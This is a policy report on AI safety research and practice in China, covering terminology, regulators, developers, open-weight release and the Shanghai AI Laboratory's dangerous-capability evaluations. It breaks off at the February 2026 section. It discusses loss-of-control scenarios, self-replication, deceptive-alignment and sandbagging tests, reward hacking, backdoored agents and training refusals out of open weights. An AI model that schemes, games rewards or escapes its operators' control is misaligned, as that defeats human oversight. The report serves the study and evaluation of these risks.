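# AI safety in China: the growth of research and policy attention, and the gap with practice

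## The Chinese term for safety, the main bodies, and what would count as practice

AI safety in China is the effort by Chinese scientists, officials and companies to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. For years, most of this work concerned what AI systems may show or tell the public. Worry about catastrophes came later. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found the first signs of this worry among leading Chinese scientists around 2020 and a quick rise in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared.

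Chinese models have meanwhile come close to the best American ones. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), it had replaced the most advanced model from the American company Anthropic at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so the precautions Moonshot took or skipped also matter outside China.

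### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from people who mean harm. In Chinese AI policy, the word covers both and much more. A document about "AI anquan" may deal with hackers breaking into a model, a chatbot's answers about Taiwan, or an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not make clear which one the Chinese author meant.

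The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and the translator's choice can change what a policy appears to promise. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that sets the country's economic and social direction, adopted a resolution on reform. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, printed extracts in Chinese beside the official English. One promises to "strengthen the cybersecurity system" and to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese uses *anquan* in both halves, but the official translation has "security" in the first and "safety" in the second. If the second were also translated as "security", the Party would be promising to protect AI systems from attack, or perhaps to protect the state from AI. With "safety", it seems to have taken up the concerns of scientists who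 fear that AI could run out of control. Sheehan, whom Bit Wise cites, took the sentence as the clearest sign so far that such concerns had reached the top leaders.

He may be right, but the sentence cannot carry that reading alone. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, official explanatory material files the item under public safety and national security, next to cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. That is the company one would expect severe risks to keep. It is also a very broad category. When the head of China's internet regulator discussed the resolution a month later, he spoke of holding *anquan* "bottom lines" by writing standards, and the translators of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* left the word as "safety/security". (Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and describes itself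 as independent of any government.)

Sometimes neither "safety" nor "security" conveys what an *anquan* document is mainly about. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The committee's own English title uses "security". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) titled its translation *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, because it judged that the text is mostly about accidents and unforeseen problems, with little on deliberate sabotage. But according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), the draft national standard on the same requirements deals chiefly with output the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of its monopoly on power.

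This is why some observers distrust any talk of a common cause. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, argued in 2025 that Western analysts were imagining a convergence. Its best evidence is the finished standards, which list 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The group then asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Two named no programmes and gave a stock reply about the government's care for ethnic cultures. The third named some and added praise for official policy.

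There is good evidence of what companies must test for, but weaker evidence of what Chinese institutions worry about, because the word *anquan* (safety) can cover content control and catastrophic risk at once. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, agree that before late 2022 "AI safety" in China had largely meant content control. They add that a growing number of senior academics and experts close to the government then began to press for work on catastrophic risks. Content control remained a concern. A Chinese text on *anquan* is therefore best judged by the harms it names. It is evidence of attention to severe risk if it names biological weapons or AI systems that escape their operators, but not if it names only social stability and illegal content.

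"Controllable" is also ambiguous. Senior leaders have said for years that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan concluded from the context that they mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, rather than preventing runaway machines.

### Frontier risk and loss of control

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier risk* is the risk of severe harm from these models, including cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct. For example, a system that copied itself to outside computers and kept working after its operators tried to shut it down would be out of their control, while a chatbot that invents a court case has made an error its operators can fix.

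With weapons and most cyberattacks, a person who wants to do damage uses the model as a helper, but loss of control requires no such person. A joint statement makes the same distinction. It came from a meeting convened by Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, the statement warned of malicious people misusing frontier systems in the near term, and of a serious risk that future systems may escape human control altogether.

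Chinese official texts now contain the idea too. The standards committee's first AI Safety Governance Framework, of September 2024, allows that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, reproduce itself and compete with humans for control. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) points out that this comes at the very end of a long list, after leaked state secrets, fake news and discrimination, and that the framework binds nobody. The committee's own English version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, moves between "safety" and "safety and security" within a few lines. President Xi Jinping was more direct in July 2026. In a speech in Shanghai, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes, he called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is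 an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI.)

Many real harms fall outside frontier risk, including biased decisions, leaked personal data, deepfakes and lost jobs. Concordia AI makes the same distinction in its survey of Chinese technical papers, separating tests for power-seeking and for chemical or biological misuse from tests for toxicity, bias and "content security".

### The bodies and the companies

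The Party leadership under Xi sets the direction in speeches and plenum documents. Below it, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services open to the public, and developers must file a model with it before launch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the industry's growth. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also tests models. Companies register, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

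The standards committee in the examples above is National Technical Committee 260, or TC260. Its formal name places it under the national standards administration, though China Media Project describes it as working within the CAC. Companies signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which has ties to CAICT. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to state-backed AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which study and test advanced AI.

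Much of the research comes from two government-backed laboratories, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and from universities such as Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of a safety institute, shortlists both laboratories, along with TC260 and a governance institute at Tsinghua.

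These groups sometimes work together. The Shanghai laboratory, half a dozen universities and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft TC260's 2024 requirements, as did Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, companies that would then have to follow them.

Nine developers matter most:

| Company | Who they are | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing group | Qwen |
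| ByteDance | Developer of TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin | Doubao, Seed |
| Tencent | Owner of WeChat | Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Search company | Ernie |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou start-up with ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek V and R series |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up | Kimi |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai abroad) | Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University | GLM |
| MiniMax | Shanghai company | MiniMax |
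| StepFun | Shanghai start-up | Step |

### Open-weight release

Many of these companies give their models away by publishing the *weights*, or parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, as a model released this way is called, and run it on their own computers, study it and modify it (*Beyond DeepSeek*, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 2025). The alternative is to keep the weights on the company's servers and let customers send in requests.

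If a company keeps a model's weights private and users find a way to get weapons advice out of it, the company can add a filter, close accounts, retrain the model or switch it off. Once the company has published the weights, it can do none of this to the copies, and taking the file down from the original site doesn't remove it from the thousands of machines that already hold it. The copies keep the model's training to refuse dangerous requests but not the company's own filters and monitoring, and a user who can modify the weights can try to train the refusals away. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to install it. Developers therefore have to do any testing they plan for an open-weight model before releasing it.

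Openness also has some safety benefit, because outside researchers can test an open-weight model without asking permission and without the company's own filters.

Chinese firms differ on whether to release their models openly. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that ByteDance opens some models and keeps others closed. Technicians at Moonshot told its writer that their research team liked open release, while the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed model. The state has so far let firms choose. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see their open distribution as an unacceptable risk. That may change somewhat. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that Beijing may introduce graded rules,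 and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. In late October it covered new Chinese export controls on AI, which it judged do not mean the end of open weights.

### Six questions about practice

Papers, speeches and framework documents are evidence of attention to safety. Practice is what a developer does with a particular model, and one can ask six questions about it.

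1. Does the developer publish a *frontier safety framework*, that is, a policy stating which test results trigger which precautions? A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to count, since no test result could ever break it.
2. Does it run *dangerous-capability tests* before release? These check whether a model could give real help with severe harm or cause it by itself. The 2,000-question bank does not qualify, because it checks whether the answers are acceptable and not what the model is able to do.
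3. Does it publish the results, with enough detail on the method for someone else to judge them?
4. Does it ship *safeguards* that work? A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully, such as trained refusal or a filter. It has to hold up against people who try to get round it, and in an open-weight model those people can alter the model itself.
5. Does it report incidents, including those that happen inside the company and that outsiders would never otherwise hear of?
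6. Does it let outsiders check? The scientists' joint statement asked governments to require third-party audits of both information security and model safety. Open weights meet part of this demand, because anyone can examine the finished model. They reveal nothing about the company's internal tests or its unreleased systems.

Chinese companies have themselves accepted a good part of this list, although some of it reflects foreign habits. The published safety framework, for example, began as a Western practice. Singer and Sheehan found that the safety commitments Chinese developers announced around the time of DeepSeek's R1 model, in early 2025, closely resemble those that international companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. China Media Project doubts that the signatories meant the same thing by "safety", and the way to find out is to look at what they did next.

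Missing results are harder to interpret, because a company that publishes none may have run no tests, or may have run tests and not disclosed the results. Chinese official bodies can be opaque too. CSET noted in late 2025 that the standards authorities often withheld the full text of new generative-AI safety standards for months. A lack of public evidence is a strong sign that a company doesn't publish results or undergo outside checks, since both are meant to be public, but a much weaker sign that it doesn't test at all.

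People also use the word "gap" for two different comparisons. Some mean that Chinese developers do less about severe risks than American or British ones. Others mean that Chinese developers do less than the concern among China's own scientists, officials and leaders would suggest. This report is about the second gap, between attention and practice inside China, and discusses foreign companies mainly as a guide to what a developer can feasibly do. The first gap can narrow while the second stays the same. For example, if every American company stopped publishing its test results, Chinese developers would compare better with their rivals even if they did no more to test their own models for help with biological weapons.

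## Papers and public statements by Chinese researchers

### Counting the papers

Chinese researchers published about 7 papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, according to Concordia AI, which keeps a public database of them. Most of the rise came within a few months. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that.

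Output then held steady for the rest of 2024, and Concordia AI wondered whether interest had levelled off, but output later rose again. By about July 2026, when Concordia AI published the latest edition of its report, the database showed 50 to 60 papers a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a dispatch by the American podcaster Nathan Labenz. Labenz calls this a more than tenfold rise, counting from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. Counting from Concordia AI's own figure of seven, the rise is seven- or eightfold. He also guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, which would mean that China has either caught up already or is still as much as several times behind.

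Concordia AI includes a paper in the database if Chinese authors contributed substantially to it and it studies either a large general-purpose model or an AI model built for scientific research. Preprints, which no journal has reviewed, count the same as published papers. Safety work on smaller models is left out, so the total excludes a good deal of relevant research.

In another respect the rule is loose, because "frontier" refers to the model, not the harm. A paper on watermarking a chatbot's output, so that readers can tell a machine wrote it, counts as frontier safety research. So does a paper on FLAMES, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that checks, among other things, whether a model respects Chinese values such as harmony. The total is so broad that it is well above the number of Chinese papers about biological weapons or loss of control.

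Concordia AI also counts research groups. It calls a group "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers. The May 2024 list had 11 groups, down from 13 the previous October, because Concordia AI had tightened its criteria. By December there were 24. The number of papers per month had hardly changed since May, so Concordia AI suggests that more researchers were making safety their main subject. That is plausible, but part of the increase may be due to the database covering about twenty months by December instead of thirteen, which gave slower groups more time to reach three papers.

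These counts give little evidence of quality. Eight of the 11 groups in May 2024 had a senior safety author who had won or come close to a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of the field by citations. Concordia AI takes this as a good sign for their safety work, but it also calls the measures incomplete and lagging, and they cover a researcher's whole career. The counts also don't show what share of Chinese AI research is about safety. Chinese institutions publish a great many AI papers, so safety papers could multiply and still be a tiny share of the total.

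Concordia AI also has some stake in the field it describes. It runs fellowships and forums to build up AI safety in China, and it discloses that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The database is public, so readers can at least check the entries.

### What the papers are about

The two largest subjects in 2024 were alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend) and robustness (making it withstand attacks). Some of this work is close to ordinary engineering, but some deals directly with severe harm. Tianjin University's OpenEval, for example, tests models for "power-seeking" and for a readiness to cooperate with other AI systems. Researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test for the misuse of AI in chemistry.

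Few papers in the first months of 2024 covered interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, but their number and share had grown by the end of the year. Researchers also turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Seventeen of the 2024 papers had "agent" in the title.

After visiting China, Labenz thought the papers closely resembled Western ones. At one event he describes, the presenters said they were inspired by American and British groups such as METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers who copy a Western test for deception are still testing for deception, so the resemblance makes it harder to argue that "safety" in these papers only means censorship.

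### Universities, state laboratories and companies

University laboratories account for most of the key groups and most of their growth. Among the state-backed laboratories, the Shanghai AI Laboratory does by far the most safety research. It produces about one in ten of the papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, and has a dedicated safety programme (the next section covers its risk evaluations). It also develops the InternLM models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has not produced much safety research, and ChinaTalk notes that safety is not the main focus of either laboratory.

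Company researchers entered the field later. Concordia AI counted two company laboratories among the key groups in May 2024. One was apparently Microsoft's, and the other was ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose safety papers came from researchers in the United States. By the end of the year, the number of company laboratories had risen to five.

ByteDance's team worked on unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model after training. This could matter a great deal for open-weight models, because users can't extract knowledge that a model no longer has. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put one of the team's unlearning papers on its list of the best safety papers of 2023. Researchers from Tencent's WeChat AI group and Peking University planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave, in agents that shop online. Tencent also published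 a long report around the start of 2024 with a full chapter on aligning large models with human values.

Alibaba's report from the same months covered robustness, human values and watermarks. A later Alibaba report, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, describes the company's alignment work, red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and content-screening tools. Baidu's security team also wrote about red-teaming in April 2024, but mainly as a way to meet Chinese content rules. The article mentions biological misuse when it describes what OpenAI did with GPT-4.

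More recent company work deals with *reward hacking*, where a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June 2026 on how to reward coding agents reliably. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville quotes the paper's conclusion that reward hacking can't be patched like a bug, because it results from training a system hard towards an imperfect goal. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents.

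Research on agents that cheat on tests is safety research, since an agent that cheats may also break out of the limits its operators set. Companies would want this research even if they weren't concerned about catastrophe, because a coding agent that fakes its results is a bad product. Research on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen has no such commercial return, and the company publications described here contain little of it.

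A published paper does not mean that anyone applied its findings to a model the public can download. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said he was pursuing "superalignment", or keeping very advanced AI in line with human values, but Zhipu had published no research on it by May 2024. In its technical paper for the V2 model, DeepSeek called alignment with human values the ultimate objective but discussed no safety benchmarks. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 3.6% of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

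### Five scientists on extreme risk

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy, has been writing about extreme risk for over a decade. In a 2015 article he argued that nothing fundamental stops a machine from matching or surpassing the human brain. He hoped such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it might be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six co-authors wrote one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person's mind can). They attributed these risks to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people can't control.

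*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, is fairly critical of a paper by Huang and his colleagues. They suggest instilling human values through evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by varying it and keeping the best versions. A paragraph later, they call this extremely difficult and say only a copy of a whole human brain would work. The essay treats the passage as loosely related thoughts rather than a research plan, which seems fair.

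Huang's position on slowing AI development is also unclear. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. In mid-2025 he said that people should build better defences rather than slow progress, which he compared to making a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear that is too sharp. He gave no sign of regretting the letter. He has also called for investing as much in addressing the risks as in development, though his own academy does not do so.

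Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later and has put more resources behind it. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other climbs at 45 degrees. Nobody has a unit of safety that can be compared with a unit of capability, so the law works better as a slogan than as a rule. Zhou also wants developers to build safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. His laboratory's main example is the model SafeWork-R1, but according to the essay, its training does not obviously differ from leading developers' standard methods.

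Zhang Bo helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only once machines were about as clever as humans, yet "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks whose behaviour their makers can't predict or explain, which is a real problem but a milder one than a system its operators can't stop. At the time, he worried about fraud with deepfakes and dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons.

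Zhang also takes the stronger version seriously. He says that if machines become more intelligent than people, people will lose control of them, so such machines need restrictions. He thinks this involves a built-in conflict, because a machine that obeys completely can't be very intelligent. Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua, seems more hopeful. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he proposed working towards "provably safe AGI", meaning systems that could be mathematically proven safe. If Zhang is right that intelligence requires some freedom from control, no useful system could be proven completely obedient, though it might still be possible to prove that a system will never do certain specific things.

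Zeng Yi, dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, goes furthest in calling for a slowdown. In January 2026 he told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that current safety methods will probably fail with superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race towards it. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, notes that Zeng also recommended following Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, and reads the interview as a sign that he is aligned with the Party's international strategy. That recommendation reveals little about Zeng's own views, since few people would argue against Xi's initiative in that newspaper. His doubts about current safety methods are better evidence, because he could easily have kept them to himself.

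Much of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Huang has generally expected it around 2045. Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped Yao convene the scientists' joint statement described earlier, said in late 2025 that AI would need at least another 20 years to equal humans. On that view, severe risk deserves research now but hardly justifies emergency restrictions on development. One major state-affiliated think tank reasoned similarly in a report covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. It accepted that AGI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. Someone who accepted the rest of the argument but expected AGI sooner would have reason to give the problem higher priority.

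### Joint statements

The Carnegie Endowment's account of CnAISDA's origins (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures later signed a global statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The most detailed texts came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023.

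At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems:

- copying or improving themselves without human approval
- seeking power
- helping to develop weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving people

The signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, who heads a governance institute at Tsinghua; leaders of the Beijing Academy; and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu. At a meeting in Venice that September, participants called for frontier safety frameworks, better coordination of domestic oversight and worldwide funding for safety research.

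The signatories may not all support the same level of spending on safety. In the statements from the first two meetings, they asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. When Zhang Ya-Qin and other leading Chinese figures individually backed a minimum for companies, they suggested between 10% and 20%. Even 10% would be a large commitment. Ant Group, the payments company, says that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models work on ethics, but Concordia AI could not verify this, and "ethics" may cover a wide range of work.

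### How far to trust the statements

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and may sometimes repeat a message they have been told to spread, but have considerable freedom on questions the leadership hasn't settled. The essay also rejects the suspicion that their statements about AI risk are a show for foreigners, because most of its material comes from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

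Some experts may have other motives, such as wanting to look like members of a far-sighted global elite. According to the essay, this is most likely when an expert's interest is recent and shallow. Zhang Bo has a reason to stress the danger because he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. But he has done so for years, often while criticizing the kind of technology that made the field rich.

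The average Chinese AI researcher's beliefs are harder to determine. The three scientists in the essay were chosen because they were among the most vocal, and Concordia AI deliberately focused its review of expert opinion in 2024 on people who had expressed concern. Polls of the public don't show what researchers believe either. In March 2024 The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, found that 63% of respondents thought AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of them were under 35, and it is unclear what the pollsters meant by "loss of control".

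### Who has a say over releases

Huang and Zhou lead laboratories that release models, so both can act on their views there, but neither runs the companies behind Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi. Zhou can also act through the standards committee TC260, where he chairs the new AI safety working group. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Yao, Zhang Bo and Zeng can advise and persuade others.

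Some scientists who worry about AI can reach officials. In late 2023, Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, warned of the "extinction of humanity" in newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, spoke to delegates of China's top political advisory body about loss of control. If worried scientists change what companies release, they will probably do so through officials who can set rules.

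Company leaders, who have the most direct control over AI development, disagree about how dangerous it could become. In June 2024 the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to wipe out humanity, and Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November 2025 that AI would not surpass humans for "a very long time". Zhang Peng of Zhipu is the clearest case of a red lines signatory who runs a leading developer, so Zhipu's releases are a fair test of how much his signature affects what the company does. ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, also signed, but in a personal capacity.

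## Experiments on dangerous capabilities at Chinese institutes

Zhou Bowen and Zeng Yi both run institutes that test AI models for severe risks. Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory published large sets of results in July 2025 and February 2026, and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance released a broader test in 2026. The Shanghai reports include enough detail on tasks, scores and formulas for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic. This makes them good evidence of what Chinese evaluators can do, although doing so also reveals some problems.

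### Lines and zones

The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method for judging how dangerous a model is and what its developer should do about it. The laboratory then applied the method to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

An evaluator starts by describing how a harm could come about, including the setting in which someone uses the model, the source of the threat, and the capabilities the model would need. In biology, the setting might be a novice's home with basic equipment, or a good laboratory with a group of several hundred researchers. Expert advice on a failed experiment would probably help the novice more, because the large group already has people who can work out what went wrong.

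From such scenarios the evaluator derives two thresholds. A *red line* is an outcome nobody should accept, and a *yellow line* is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. The lines mark off three zones, each with its own action:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control how it deploys the model.
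- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has brought the risk down.

These zones are the laboratory's attempt to put Zhou's "AI-45° Law" into practice. A developer whose model has become more dangerous has to add safeguards before continuing as usual.

The July 2025 study covered seven areas:

| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
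| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and simulated attacks on networks | Green for all models |
| Biological and chemical | Laboratory troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge, refusal of harmful requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and of other models | Yellow for most models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, deliberately doing badly on tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
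| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Pretending to share the developer's aim while pursuing another | Green for all models |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on fraud | No zone |

(A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.)

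None of the 18 models crossed a red line. Eight came from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the rest came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

The green result for AI research comes from a test for hidden aims, which the February 2026 edition calls "Deceptive Alignment Evaluation". The result therefore provides little evidence about how much AI research these models could do alone.

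### From a hacking puzzle to a zone

The laboratory's work on cyber offence is an example of how it uses tasks to assign a zone. One of the two cyber-offence tests uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice computer and finds a hidden piece of text. The researchers took 40 professional-level puzzles from CyBench, a public collection. They gave each model a short description of the puzzle and a computer with internet access and the usual security tools. Each model had one run at each puzzle, with up to three answers and 30 messages.

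They then turned the results into a "safety score", which is 1 minus the share of puzzles solved. The yellow line is a score of 0.6, so a model sets off the warning if it solves more than 16 of the 40 puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most, with 10 (25%), for a safety score of 0.75. OpenAI's o4-mini and two Claude models from Anthropic solved nine each. All of them were well within the green zone.

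The other test, PACEBench, is closer to a real attack. It had 15 scenarios: nine with a single known software flaw, three with several machines, one in which the model had to break into one machine to reach the next, and two behind firewalls. Each model had five attempts at each scenario. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7%, which gives a safety score of 0.583, much nearer to this test's yellow line of 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 was the best Chinese model, at 13.3%. No model finished the chain of attacks or got past a properly configured firewall.

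The basis for the thresholds is weak. The researchers proposed 0.6 and 0.5 from their own results, and gave no argument that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 40% of these puzzles. They call the thresholds a preliminary reference. At the end of the cyber chapter, they also admit that frontier models may already have crossed the yellow lines, although the report's abstract states without qualification that none has.

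The cyber red line is even vaguer. A model would cross it by becoming able to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks, and the researchers accept that current benchmarks are not realistic enough to test for this. The finding of "no red line crossed" is therefore weak for cyberattacks, because no score on either test could have shown a crossing.

The safety score also fits badly with the AI-45° Law. Zhou wants safety to rise along with capability, but if the safety score is 1 minus the model's success at hacking, a model that is better at hacking gets a lower score by definition, however well its developer has trained it to refuse criminals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* presents the falling safety scores of stronger models as a sign of an inherent trade-off between capability and safety, but much of that trade-off is built into the formula.

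### Did the models do their best?

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Evaluators call bringing out an ability *elicitation*. A determined attacker would put effort into elicitation, so a test with little of it can make a model look safer than it is.

The Shanghai results depended heavily on the set-up. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B solved 5% of the hacking puzzles with its reasoning mode off and 17.5% with it on, and its PACEBench score rose from zero to 10%. The researchers changed only that setting, without retraining the model or giving it better tools.

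The limit on messages probably mattered too. Many runs failed because the model ran out of turns, including runs by DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, the strongest models in the puzzle test. The researchers attributed this to the models' limited reasoning or knowledge. That may be right for most of the puzzles, but checking would require giving the models more turns. Extra guesses would not have helped much, since 83 of the 90 successful runs found the flag with the first answer.

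In biology, the researchers say they tested under "low-elicitation conditions". They also gave the models no outside tools in several tests designed for models that have them, and they warn readers to treat those results with caution.

### Biology and the yellow zone

The biological yellow lines have a firmer basis than the cyber ones because they start from human experts' performance. For laboratory troubleshooting, the researchers used two tests. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find an error planted in a laboratory procedure, and ProtocolQA consists of multiple-choice questions about why an experiment failed. Human experts get 38.4% right on the first and 79.0% on the second, so their error rates are 61.6% and 21.0%. The yellow line is the average of these error rates, 41.3%. A model with a lower average error rate troubleshoots better than the experts.

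On the same measure, every model stayed in the green zone. The closest to leaving it was o4-mini, with an average error rate of about 45%, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suspect that better elicitation would have moved the best models out of the zone. The average also doesn't show that o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the human experts on BioLP-Bench by more than six percentage points.

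The laboratory's score for hazardous knowledge combines what a model knows with what it refuses to tell. It is the average of four numbers: the share of wrong answers on a quiz about dangerous biology, the share of wrong answers on questions about which proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. A lower score is worse, and the yellow line is 55%.

The formula puts only two models above the line when applied to the published scores. Claude Sonnet 4, at about 57%, showed considerable knowledge but refused most of the harmful requests. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, at about 64%, also refused most of them and showed less knowledge. Qwen-3-32B scored lowest, at about 21%. It did well on the quiz and refused only 19% of the requests in the harder of the two sets.

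Although nearly every model fell below the line, the laboratory wrote only that it could not rule out the yellow zone. It had good reason to be cautious. The human score on the dangerous-biology quiz came from just two experts working without reference material, and every model beat it, including a small Alibaba model. Earlier trials, which the report cites, found that models gave people no significant help beyond what they could get from the internet alone, even though GPT-4 got 60% to 75% of the quiz right. A model that does well on the quiz may therefore not help someone build a weapon. Testing this would have required trials with human participants, and the researchers ran none in this area.

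The refusal rates are stronger evidence because they measure something a developer can fix. On openly harmful chemistry questions, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B refused 1.3% and DeepSeek-V3 3.3%. Some American models also had low refusal rates, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (10.4%). Only Llama-3.1-8B refused at least half of the questions.

### The February 2026 follow-up

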